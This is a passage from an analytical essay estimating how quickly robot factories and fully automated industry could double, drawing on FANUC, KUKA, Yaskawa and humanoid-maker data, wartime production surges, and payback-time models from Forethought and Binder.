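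These figures only show that the soil contains the right elements. A factory with enough silicon may still be unable to make a chip.

Imports would also have become a serious burden as the factories multiplied. If each 100-ton copy needed 5 tons from Earth and every factory built a replica, the 256 copies built in the tenth working year would need 1,280 tons. Delivering that at 25 tons per mission, the capacity implied by the Apollo comparison, would take 51 missions over two calendar years. The copies built in the twentieth working year would need more than 52,000 missions.

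### Closure in today's robot plants

Closure by mass makes sense for a lunar factory because rockets have to lift the imports. For a factory on Earth, closure by value is usually more useful because it gives more weight to parts that are light but hard to make. One simple measure is a plant's value added (the value of its output minus what it paid for parts, materials and energy) divided by the value of its output.

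Unitree seems to do very well by this measure. Cheng reports in *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* that the company's gross margin was 59.5% for the first three quarters of 2025. Its cost of goods sold, which normally includes factory wages as well as parts, was therefore 40.5% of revenue. Unless Unitree bought a lot that it didn't count in that cost, its value added was around 60% of its output or more.

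But this percentage depends on the price. If Unitree cut its prices by 40% and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would fall to 32.5%, even though it would still make the same parts. A high margin can come from good design or weak competition, and neither would help a factory copy itself without suppliers.

A better measure would be the share of the whole plant's replacement cost that the plant could supply itself. KUKA's line cost about 20 million yuan and has 12 working robots. If similar robots cost 200,000 yuan each, which is an assumption, they would account for 2.4 million yuan, or 12% of the line's cost. If assembly from finished parts added a fifth of each robot's value, the line's own work would supply 2.4% of its replacement cost, and less if the building were included.

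FANUC would score considerably higher because it also makes some of its own factory equipment, but it does not publish enough data to calculate a percentage. To copy its factories, it would still have to buy the reducers for the robots, the chips for the controllers, the steel for the machine tools and the factory buildings.

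## How fast have robot factories and robot output grown?

Robot makers have been building new factories and raising their output for more than 40 years. This growth shows how fast the industry has expanded in practice, though it was not replication, because it relied on human workers and outside suppliers. Anyone who expects much faster growth has to explain what has limited it so far.

### FANUC since 1981

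FANUC's early output is uncertain. Cooper reported in May 1981 that the plant near Mount Fuji made 350 robots a month. In August 1983, The Christian Science Monitor reported that FANUC would double its output to about 185 robots a month starting in September, which implies that it was making about 90. If both reports are right, output fell by almost three quarters in two years.

The 1983 figure is more believable. According to *Fanuc Ltd*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, robots were a tiny share of sales when the company began selling them in 1975, and its head set out to increase that share in the 1980s. A large fall in output would be surprising during such a push. Cooper's 350 could have been a target or included other machines. With a staff of 100, the lower figure of about 90 robots a month raises the estimate of labour per robot from 48 hours to about 180.

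By 2017 FANUC could make 6,000 robots a month, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot*. In April of that year it announced a factory that would raise this to 11,000 in August 2018. Going from 185 to 11,000 is a 59.5-fold increase in 35 years, so the doubling time is

35 × ln 2 / ln 59.5 = 5.9 years.

Starting from Cooper's figure instead gives a doubling time of 7.5 years, so the conflict between the two reports matters less than it might seem. Ending the series in 2017, just before the new factory, gives 6.7 years. The calculation also compares planned output in 1983 with capacity in 2018. FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month in July 2021, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), and using that figure gives about 7 years.

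| Date | Robots a month | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | 350 | Output, according to Cooper; doubtful |
| September 1983 | About 185 | Planned output |
| 2017 | 6,000 | Capacity |
| August 2018 | 11,000 | Capacity |
| July 2021 | About 8,000 | Output |
| July 2021 to August 2023 | About 10,000 | Average output, worked out from running totals |
| July 2022 | 14,000 | Capacity that FANUC was working towards |

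FANUC's running totals show a similar pattern. FANUC (2023) states that it had made 500,000 robots by 2017, 40 years after its first, and had shipped one million by August 2023. The second half million took about six years. FANUC averaged roughly 5,800 robots a month between the 500,000th and the 750,000th, which came in mid-2021, and about 10,000 a month over the following two years.

Capacity seems to have grown more slowly since 2018. In January 2022 it was still 11,000 robots a month, according to FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2022). The company expected to reach about 14,000 by using free space and working more efficiently, and it was studying whether it could make 16,500 without new buildings. In July 2026, FANUC (2026) told investors that it had expanded its robot capacity and had "room to manufacture more", but it gave no number. If capacity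 is now between 14,000 and 16,500, it has grown by 27 to 50% in eight years, a doubling time of 14 to 23 years.

### KUKA and Yaskawa

KUKA's expansion in China fell well short of its plans. In 2017 the company was doubling the capacity of its Shanghai plant from 10,000 to 20,000 robots a year, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Kuka to double production capacity in China* (2017). KUKA (2018) then announced that its new Shunde site would be able to make 75,000 a year by 2024, bringing its total to 100,000. Wang's figure for Shunde in early 2025 is around 30,000 a year, 40% of the planned 75,000.

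Plans can also underestimate output. In the South China Morning Post, He Huifeng described an earlier proposal by KUKA's owner, Midea, for a Foshan factory that would make only 2,000 industrial robots a year, along with 5,000 commercial ones.

Output at Shunde still grew quickly. *Midea and KUKA worked to build an intelligent manufacturing technological park* (Jersey, 2021) gives an expected output of 14,000 robots for 2021. If output rose to 30,000 in 2024, it doubled about every 2.7 years. Steady growth at that rate would have produced about 85,000 robots over the four years. *Midea Group Unveils Humanoid Robot Prototype, Boosts R&D in Robotics and AI* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports just over 80,000 since the site opened, so the yearly figures are probably a little high but roughly right.

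Yaskawa, another large Japanese robot maker, planned a smaller expansion. Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* describes a 28,000-square-metre factory in Kitakyushu that would raise the group's capacity from 5,400 robots a month to about 8,100. Yaskawa intended to start building it in the 2024 fiscal year and open it in 2025. The planned investment was around 20 billion yen, or about 620,000 yen for each robot added to yearly capacity.

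One new factory can add 50% to a large robot maker's capacity, or more than 80% for FANUC in 2018. Capacity grows much more slowly over the long run because these companies build such factories only every few years.

### The world's robots

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That number had more than doubled in seven years. At 9% a year, it would take eight years to double again, so growth has slowed slightly.

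Some new robots only replace old ones. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* gives more exact IFR figures, a stock of nearly 5.08 million robots and 603,000 installations in 2025. Growth of 9% means the stock rose by about 420,000, so the other 180,000 or so installations, almost a third of the year's total, replaced robots that went out of use.

China accounts for most of the recent growth. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that China's stock of factory robots passed 2 million in 2024, after doubling within three years. In 2025 Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots, 59,000 more than the year before. Worldwide installations rose by about 60,000, so total installations outside China hardly changed.

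IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At the growth rate this implies from 2025 to 2029, installations would double every 9.6 years. IFR is forecasting what customers will buy, and factories could presumably make more if they had the orders.

Other kinds of robot have grown much faster than arms. Denain and Rivière estimated these doubling times from production between 2022 and 2025:

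| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |

Output of robot arms has grown slowly because of limited demand rather than any great difficulty in making them. Manufacturers make far fewer arms than drones, yet drone output doubles about three times as fast. Arms are an old product with established customers. After a long plateau, their production picked up again in the 2010s because expanding Chinese manufacturers needed them.

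Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable than the humanoid one. Companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work, and Chinese makers have cut prices to over 90% below those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. Humanoid output started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. If humanoid output kept doubling at about the same rate, manufacturers would make around 75 million in 2031, more than 4,000 times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation highly speculative.

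### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Fast growth has continued so far in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brings the total to over 38,000. If companies ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. That is a doubling time of about 7 months.

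Other counts differ widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a firm that counted only 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of the year. A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). The counts probably include different robots. PrimeBOT made 5,000 of its consumer humanoids in two weeks that autumn, a rate of 130,000 a year, so the world's growth rate could change greatly depending on whether a count includes one maker of cheap models.

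Few of these robots do manufacturing work. World Journal reports that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data. ITHome attributes most of the third quarter's growth to service work such as guiding visitors, and expects one Chinese theme park operator to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still running trials. DCNews reports that car makers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten each.

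The six- or seven-month doubling time is therefore good evidence that manufacturers can expand quickly from a small base, but it is not evidence that robots are speeding up their own production. Output can keep doubling at that rate only if theme parks and laboratories keep buying humanoids, or if the robots become useful enough for factories to take over as customers.

### How long a new factory takes

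A company that wants to grow beyond its existing plants has to wait out a construction lag, the delay between committing resources to a new plant and getting output from it. Denain and Rivière estimate this lag at 10 to 12 months for a typical factory in China, and 6 to 9 months if demand is massive and funding is unlimited. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an old one can be much quicker. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

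Robot makers' own schedules mostly fit these ranges. Midea planned to spend 800 million yuan and half a year building six plants in Shunde, according to Jersey. FANUC allowed 16 months between announcing its 2018 factory in Japan and opening it, though it must have done some planning earlier. It allows about 20 months from announcement to completion for its Michigan site, and any robots made there would come later.

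The time it takes to build a factory delays growth but doesn't set a fixed limit on its speed. A company with one factory could start building ten more at the same time and have eleven a year later, if it could find the builders, equipment and parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. China could probably start building that many within a year or two, but the plants' owners would need to be confident of selling the robots.

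### What wartime surges achieved

Wars show how fast production can grow when buyers are desperate and governments pay. Denain and Rivière compared the factor by which output rose each year before and after such shocks. The last column of the table below converts the factor after the shock into a doubling time.

| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
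| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

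The drone figures look too low. Denain and Rivière also write that production of these drones began in artisan workshops and grew to over 2 million a year, which would take much faster growth than 32% a year. The row's figures are closer to the growth of the whole drone industry.

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying these multipliers to today's robot growth, they get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the mature types. For arms alone, they get 10 to 20 months, and even 20 months would be about five times as fast as the current trend.

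It is unclear whether robot makers could match this. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks and aircraft, while robot makers would have to outbid other users of the same plants. But robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to their buyers than anything in the table, so they would attract more money. The surges also had limits. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to establish despite massive government funding, and military output fell sharply as soon as demand ended.

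Denain and Rivière assume humanoid output of about 200,000 a year when a surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. If output then grew as it did in the historical cases, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factory construction and the supply of reducers, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable (a doubling time of 9 to 12 months) and 5 to 10 million plausible (6 to 8 months).

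### Did orders or production set the pace?

Growth is demand-limited if a manufacturer could make more than it can sell, and supply-limited if it has orders it cannot fill. Only supply-limited growth is good evidence of how fast factories can expand.

In mid-2021, FANUC made about 8,000 robots a month, 73% of its capacity of 11,000. Three years earlier, it had nearly doubled its capacity in 16 months. Repeating that expansion without a pause would have doubled capacity about every 18 months. But although robot orders had recovered strongly after falling early in the pandemic, FANUC still had capacity to spare and so had no reason to expand that fast.

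In January 2022 FANUC reported record quarterly robot orders and expected to reach full capacity soon, but a semiconductor shortage was holding back production across the company. In July it told investors that lacking even one component affects the whole manufacturing process. By April 2023 it had enough electronics for its current output but not enough mechanical parts, and it was asking suppliers to expand and looking for new ones (FANUC, 2023).

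The two years of shortage are the most useful part of the record, because FANUC was trying to make as many robots as it could. Average output from mid-2021 to August 2023 was about 25% above the level at the start. That suggests a doubling time of roughly three to four years, much shorter than FANUC's long-run average. But FANUC's factories were waiting for parts from other companies, so this rate doesn't show how fast they could have grown.

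FANUC had also expected to need a new robot factory soon. But in October 2024 its plants were less busy than a year earlier and robot customers were postponing orders, according to FANUC's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2024). In July 2026 FANUC still described new buildings as an option for the future. By then, waits for electronic and mechanical parts were getting longer again.

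Orders alone can overstate such shortages. Japanese makers received orders for 57,695 robots in April to June 2026, 19% more than a year earlier, while production rose by 11%, according to JARA's *Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* (2026). Seisanzai Japan's *Japan's industrial robot orders and production value hit record highs* (2026) reports that orders had risen by 33% in the previous quarter. But FANUC notes that customers sometimes order early when deliveries take longer, so some of these orders may replace later ones.

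KUKA seems to have had enough capacity to fill its orders in early 2025. Wang reports that the company had cut delivery times at Shunde from two or three months to two or three weeks. KUKA credited nearby suppliers and customers, but a plant with more orders than it could fill would have had trouble delivering so quickly.

FANUC's six-year doubling time therefore mostly reflects how fast its market grew, and is weak evidence of a limit on production. But this doesn't mean production could have grown many times faster. Using all its capacity in 2021 would have raised FANUC's output by 38%, less than half a doubling. Going further would have required more equipment, more parts and eventually more buildings, and parts could soon have run out, as the shortage that began later that year shows.

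### Have automated plants grown faster?

FANUC is one of the most automated robot makers but has not expanded fastest, as it should have if automation made factories easier to multiply. Industrial robot output in Guangdong province, where KUKA's Shunde plant is, rose by 31.2% in 2024 to more than 240,000, according to China Daily (2025). At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years, almost the same time as at Shunde, although few of the province's other plants are likely to have a line like KUKA's.

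The provincial count is broader than IFR's. China Daily says that Guangdong makes a third of China's industrial robots, which implies that China made about 720,000 that year, far more than the roughly 543,000 that IFR counted as installed worldwide. The growth rates may still be comparable, but Shunde is a poor test in any case, because most of its robots come from other lines and the automated line opened only in 2023.

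AgiBot, a humanoid maker whose engineers were still assembling robots by hand in 2025, increased its output from about 1,500 robots in just under a year to around 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. Leju, another humanoid maker, shipped 650 in the same six months, World Journal reports, even though its partner had opened the automated line in Foshan at the end of March. At its nameplate capacity, that line alone could have made 2,500 robots between April and June.

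Leju, the more automated company, did not grow faster than AgiBot, although AgiBot may have automated some of its assembly since 2025 and Leju may have needed time to get its line working. AgiBot's lead probably owes more to its sales than to its assembly methods. Ukraine's drone makers also expanded from workshops without building large factories first. When workers are available, hiring them and giving them benches and tools can be faster than designing, installing and programming an automated line.

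Automation would raise robot output more if factories ran short of workers before they ran short of orders or parts. When FANUC explained its shortages from 2021 to 2023, it mentioned semiconductors, plastics and mechanical parts, but not a lack of factory workers. Automating more of its own assembly would have done little to relieve those shortages.

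## Why is a robot every half hour not a fast replication rate?

KUKA's line in Shunde finishes a robot every 30 minutes, and Xinhua reports that more than 10 robots work on it. At that rate, 10 robots would make 10 more in five hours, and the 12 robots in Qiu's report would make 12 more in six hours. If every 12 new robots formed another such line, the total would pass 5 million, the number of factory robots in the world, in less than five days.

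The same calculation for FANUC gives about two weeks. Anderson reported that more than 2,700 robots worked at the headquarters site in 2014. A trade article from about the same time, zi-online's *New production capacities for CNC and servo technology*, puts FANUC's robot capacity at 5,000 a month. At that rate, the company could make 2,700 robots in 16 days. By 2021 it used more than 4,000 robots and made about 8,000 a month, which gives almost the same result.

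FANUC's robots seem to take 65 times as long as KUKA's to build a number of robots equal to their own, but that doesn't mean they work more slowly. They also help make motors, amplifiers and machine tools, whereas KUKA's assemble parts from other companies. By this measure, a factory gets faster by doing less of the work itself. If KUKA's robots in Shunde only fitted the last cover, at one a minute, their time would fall from six hours to 12 minutes.

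### Correcting the sum

If, as before, one of KUKA's arms is worth 200,000 yuan and assembly adds a fifth of that, the line adds 40,000 yuan of value every half hour, and its suppliers add the other 160,000. The line assembles 12 robots in six hours, but it takes 30 hours to add as much value as 12 robots are worth.

Robots are also only part of the line. At this price, they account for 12% of its cost of 20 million yuan. The rest presumably paid for driverless vehicles, fixtures, conveyors, test equipment and engineering work. The line has to build 500 robots to add 20 million yuan of value, which takes 250 hours.

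The building is an additional cost. Qiu reports that the whole industrial park cost 10 billion yuan and covers about 800,000 square metres, which is 12,500 yuan per square metre. If the line and its storage take up 1,000 square metres, their share is 12.5 million yuan, bringing the total to 32.5 million yuan, or 17 days of nonstop production.

Seventeen days is still very fast, but it depends on the assumption that assembly adds a fifth of an arm's value. A robot's price also covers design, software and sales, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from assembly. Another approach is to value assembly at the cost of the labour the line replaces. If assembling an arm by hand took ten hours of labour at 50 yuan an hour, the line would add only 500 yuan of value per robot and would take 3.7 years to pay for itself and its building.

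If the system includes every supplier, from the mine to the finished arm, it adds the full 200,000 yuan of value itself, so we don't need to know how much of that comes from assembly. At one arm every half hour, it adds 3.5 billion yuan a year. If it needs capital worth about twice its yearly value added, the ratio Forethought uses for American manufacturing, its buildings and equipment are worth about 7 billion yuan, of which KUKA's line would be 0.3%.

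| What the system has to reproduce | Value it adds per robot | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 robots | 200,000 yuan (parts wrongly included) | 6 hours |
| 12 robots | 40,000 yuan | 30 hours |
| The whole line | 40,000 yuan | 10 days |
| The line and its share of the building | 40,000 yuan | 17 days |
| The line and its share of the building | 500 yuan | 3.7 years |
| The line, the building and all the suppliers' plants | 200,000 yuan | About 2 years |

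The half hour has little to do with replication time, because throughput grows with the size of a system while replication time stays the same. Two identical systems would together finish a robot every 15 minutes, and a thousand would finish one every 1.8 seconds, but they would also have two or a thousand times as much to copy.

### Payback time and doubling time

A capital account replaces the count of robots with two amounts of money. *K* is the value of all the capital in use, including buildings, machines, vehicles and stocks of parts. *V* is the value that this capital adds in a year. The payback time is

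*K* / *V*.

For example, a plant with 10 billion yen of capital that adds 5 billion yen of value a year has a payback time of two years.

Suppose the owner spends all the value added on more capital of the same kind, and the new capital starts work immediately. *K* then grows by *V* per year, and *V* rises in proportion to *K*. The result is exponential growth at the continuous rate *g* = *V*/*K*, so

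doubling time = ln 2 × *K* / *V*.

With a payback time of one year, capital doubles in 0.69 years, or just over eight months. Doubling takes less time than payback because the first new machines help make the later ones. Forethought skips this compounding and treats the payback time itself as the doubling time.

The formula ignores wages and wear, and assumes that the owner takes no profit. It also assumes that every kind of building and machine is available at today's prices, and that there is a use for everything the system makes.

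A single company can grow faster than the formula allows, because it can borrow money and buy equipment that others have made. Humanoid makers have doubled their output every six or seven months this way. The formula gives the limit for a system that has to produce all its own capital, as a self-replicating industry would.

### Adding the construction lag

New factories do not start work immediately. If the construction lag is *τ* years, the capital that comes into use today was paid for out of the value added *τ* years ago, when the system was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gτ*). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

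*g* = (*V*/*K*) e^(−*gτ*).

Since *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With *V*/*K* = 1 and a lag of one year, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.61 on the right-hand side, which is higher than the guess, and a guess of 0.6 gives 0.55, which is lower. The two sides agree at 0.567, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.2 years. The table gives the doubling time in years for other cases.

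| Payback time | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The lag in building new plants matters most when capital pays for itself quickly. A one-year lag makes the doubling time 23% longer if payback takes four years, but more than twice as long if it takes six months. Binder gives a more extreme example of a robot that pays for itself in six weeks. A whole industrial system with that payback time would double about once a month without a lag, but only every five months if new plants took a year to build.

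*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about economic growth, models investment as catching up with income gradually instead of after a fixed wait. If the average delay equals the payback time, growth falls to roughly 60% of the rate without a delay, compared with 57% for a fixed lag. The exact form of the delay therefore matters little. The review predicts delays of a few years, which would slow growth after full automation by a constant factor but leave it exponential.

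The lag should also include the time needed to equip a finished building and start production. FANUC planned to finish the buildings at its Mibu site in April 2016 and begin partial production six months later, in October.

### The account of one FANUC factory

FANUC's machining factories are a better test than KUKA's line because they make parts rather than just joining finished ones. FANUC's *Factory Expansion and New Factory Construction* (2018) describes a new 23,000-square-metre machining factory at the headquarters site. The building cost about 6.5 billion yen, excluding production equipment. Each month the factory can make parts for 1,000 robots, 200 Roboshot injection-moulding machines and 50 Robocuts, which cut metal with an electrically charged wire.

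The cost of the equipment has to be estimated from Mibu, which cost roughly 100 billion yen for 254,000 square metres, including land and the first phase of equipment. That is 394,000 yen per square metre, compared with 283,000 for the machining building without equipment or land. Over the machining building's 23,000 square metres, the difference comes to about 2.5 billion yen for equipment and land. Machining probably needs more expensive equipment than making motors and electronics, as Mibu does, so a reasonable upper estimate is 6.5 billion yen, the same as the cost of the building.

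Robots would account for very little of the factory's cost. The Tsukuba machining factory has 52 to 78 robots and as many machine tools in 40,000 square metres, so a factory of 23,000 square metres with the same density would have 30 to 45 of each. FANUC's securities report for the year to March 2019 gives robot sales of 217.5 billion yen. The company was then making about 5,800 robots a month on average, so each brought in about 3.1 million yen, including any equipment sold with it. At that price, 45 robots would cost 140 million yen, or about 1% of the cost of the factory. The factory makes parts for 33 robots a day, so a replication time based on robots alone would be about a day, but it would leave out the other 99% of the cost.

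The value added is more uncertain than the cost. Borunte attributes 30% of an arm's cost to the body and other parts besides the motors, reducers and controller. Across FANUC's products, the cost of goods is about 62% of sales, so these parts would come to about 19% of a robot's price. That includes raw castings, bearings and cables. If machining accounts for a quarter to a half of that 19%, the factory adds 5 to 10% of the price of each robot, or 155,000 to 310,000 yen. Roboshots and Robocuts are mostly bulkier than robots, and each might need one to five times as much machining as a robot.

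| | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 6.5 billion yen | 6.5 billion yen |
| Equipment and land | 2.5 billion yen | 6.5 billion yen |
| Value added per robot | 310,000 yen | 155,000 yen |
| Machining per Roboshot or Robocut | 5 times a robot's | The same as a robot's |
| Value added per year | 8.4 billion yen | 2.3 billion yen |
| Payback time | 1.1 years | 5.6 years |
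| Doubling time with no lag | 0.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Doubling time with a one-year lag | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |

The true figure is probably well inside this range, because each column combines several assumptions that all shift the estimate in the same direction. Both columns assume full production and ignore wages and wear.

A second machining factory would also be of little use without more plants to make the other parts. According to zi-online, 5,000 robots a month need 350,000 motors a year, or almost six each, so the arms from this factory would need about 5,800 motors a month. That is about a tenth of the 60,000 motors a month that Mibu was designed to make, along with 35,000 amplifiers and 10,000 machine-tool controls. A tenth of Mibu's cost is 10 billion yen, about the cost of the machining factory. Machining the motor parts takes another plant. FANUC's *Construction of New Factory*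 (2019) gives the cost of one as about 12 billion yen before equipment, with a capacity of 150,000 sets of parts a month.

Yaskawa's planned factory in Kitakyushu looks much cheaper. Fukuoka Prefecture says it will handle the whole process from motor components to finished robots, at about 620,000 yen per robot of yearly capacity. If the robots sell for as much as FANUC's and the factory adds value equal to 20 to 40% of their price, its payback time is six months to a year. With a one-year lag, it would double in 0.8 to 1.2 years.

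The cost was low partly because Yaskawa chose a site inside one of its existing plants, where it already had the land and probably much of the power supply, offices and storage. Adding to a site can therefore cost much less than copying it. A company can make several cheap additions, but eventually it runs out of room and has to pay for everything again.

### FANUC as a whole

Company accounts include the land, offices and warehouses that the cost of a single factory leaves out. FANUC doesn't publish its value added, but we can estimate it by adding operating income, depreciation and staff costs. FANUC's *Consolidated Annual Financial Results For the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) gives operating income of 183.8 billion yen and depreciation of 47.8 billion.

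Staff costs are less certain. According to FANUC's securities report for the year to March 2025, the group had 10,113 employees and an average of 1,811 temporary workers. Average pay at the parent company was 11.6 million yen. If all the permanent employees earned that much, their pay would total about 118 billion yen. Staff abroad may earn less, but temporary workers and social insurance add to the total, so 120 billion yen is a reasonable estimate. An error of 20 billion yen either way would change the value added by 6%.

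On this estimate, FANUC added about 352 billion yen of value, or 41% of its sales. It had 591.4 billion yen of fixed assets and 292.2 billion yen of materials, unfinished work and finished goods. A copy of the company would need similar amounts of both before it could produce at the same rate.

| Capital counted | Value available for reinvestment | Payback time | Doubling time, no lag | Doubling time, one-year lag |
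|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets | All value added | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Fixed assets and stocks | All value added | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Fixed assets and stocks | Value added after wear | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| Fixed assets and stocks | Value added after wear and wages | 4.8 years | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |

The last two rows show how much FANUC could gain by doing without people. If it stopped paying wages and needed no extra machines to replace its staff, its doubling time without a lag would fall from 3.3 to 2.0 years. That would be a large improvement for a company, but a tiny one compared with the difference between five hours and two years. Removing people only from the factory floor would help less, because much of the pay goes to engineers, sales staff and people who service customers' machines.

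Most of FANUC's capital is also of a kind it does not make. Buildings are 57% of its fixed assets and land is 28%, while machinery and equipment are only 8%, or 46 billion yen. FANUC sells 46 billion yen of robots every 44 days, so counting only machinery would again make replication look fast.

These percentages are based on book values, which are what the company paid minus depreciation so far. Machinery usually loses its book value faster than buildings, so its share of the cost of a new FANUC would probably be higher than 8%, and the total cost would be higher too. If new buildings and equipment cost twice their book value, the payback time including stocks would rise from 2.5 to 3.7 years.

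A robot's price is a poor guide to how much capital is needed to make it. Forethought points out that the price covers only the yearly wear of the factory, as if the maker were renting it, while a fast-growing industry has to build the whole factory first. In FANUC's accounts, depreciation is 5.6% of sales, or about 170,000 yen on a robot that sells for 3.1 million. Fixed assets are 69% of yearly sales, so making one more robot a year would take about 2.1 million yen of fixed assets, or 3.2 million of capital including inventories, which is about the price of the robot.

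Suppliers need capital as well. They provide most of the other 59% of the value of FANUC's sales. If their payback time were four years, the average for FANUC and its suppliers together would be

0.41 × 2.5 + 0.59 × 4 = 3.4 years.

The four years are an assumption, and suppliers with less capital would lower the average.

The payback time also changes with demand. In the year to March 2025, FANUC's fixed assets were worth about 1.9 times its value added, assuming the same staff costs. A year later the ratio was 1.7, because the company had sold more from the factories it already owned and had slightly fewer fixed assets. Weak demand or lower prices would make the same factories look slower to replicate, even if the robots and machines worked just as well.

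FANUC has reinvested far less than it earned. According to its *Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), it invested 227 billion yen in the six years to March 2026, less than the 285 billion yen of depreciation over the same period. It ended the period with 718 billion yen in cash and bank deposits, more than the book value of all its land, buildings and machines. FANUC could have afforded a second set of factories at book value, but it had room to make more robots in its existing ones.

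## How fast could fully automated industry double with today's methods?

FANUC's capital could double in roughly two to four years if the company reinvested what it earns and could make everything it now buys. Two published estimates apply the same kind of calculation to industry as a whole, and both put the doubling time at about a year. Both assume that machines do all the work people do now, while factories, mines and power stations keep producing much as they do today. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the first estimate for Forethought in May 2025. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, published the second in 2026.

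The two estimates are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the method it trusts most, and both estimates use statistics from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They cover different shares of the economy and include different corrections.

### What factories add in a year

Forethought's preferred method uses the payback time of American manufacturing. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the doubling time is about

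5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

(The note gives both amounts in billions by mistake. Its summary table also has the fraction upside down, which would make the answer half a year.)

This leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. Adding a one-year construction lag would lengthen it to 2.0 years, so the two omissions roughly cancel. Forethought mentions that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but treats this as a small correction because companies in a hurry have built them faster.

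Wages are a larger problem, because Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. If robots cost as much as the people they replaced, only about $1.3 trillion a year would be left to reinvest, and payback would take more than four years. Forethought expects robots to be cheaper than that, and expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the robots' cost.

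In Binder's model, running plants around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, raises the growth rate by about 40% before counting the cost of robots and computers, and by 30% after. If robots and computers cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth is 25% slower than with free labour and today's hours. Forethought is therefore right about night work only if machine labour is fairly cheap. Some plants have already made this gain, including FANUC's machining factories, which run through nights and weekends. The company's fixed assets still take 1.7 years to pay back.

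Up to this point, the estimate is about two years. Forethought lowers it to one by assuming that AI would manage factories and direct robots well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That range comes from an estimate that AI could make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Multiplying these gives six, which Forethought reduces because new factories would still take time to build.

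The evidence for those factors applies poorly to an automated factory. The factor of two comes mostly from differences in output between workers, which don't exist in a factory without people. Differences between firms are more relevant, since a good manager can get more out of the same machines. However, Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* that a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and he attributes about a third of the spread between plants to differences that AI could remove. Without the management gain, Forethought's first method gives a doubling time of about two years.

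### How soon a humanoid earns its own cost

Forethought's second method starts from the wage of an American manual worker, about $40,000 a year. A robot would do the work of six such people, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and is twice as productive as the average person. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Forethought's table has this fraction, cost divided by yearly value, upside down as well.

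Forethought thinks a doubling time of five months is too short because a robot's price covers only the yearly wear on the factory that made it. If companies write off a factory over ten years but the number of robots doubles in one, the factory cost per robot is ten times what the price includes. Forethought thinks a doubling time of two years would be long enough to account for the extra cost.

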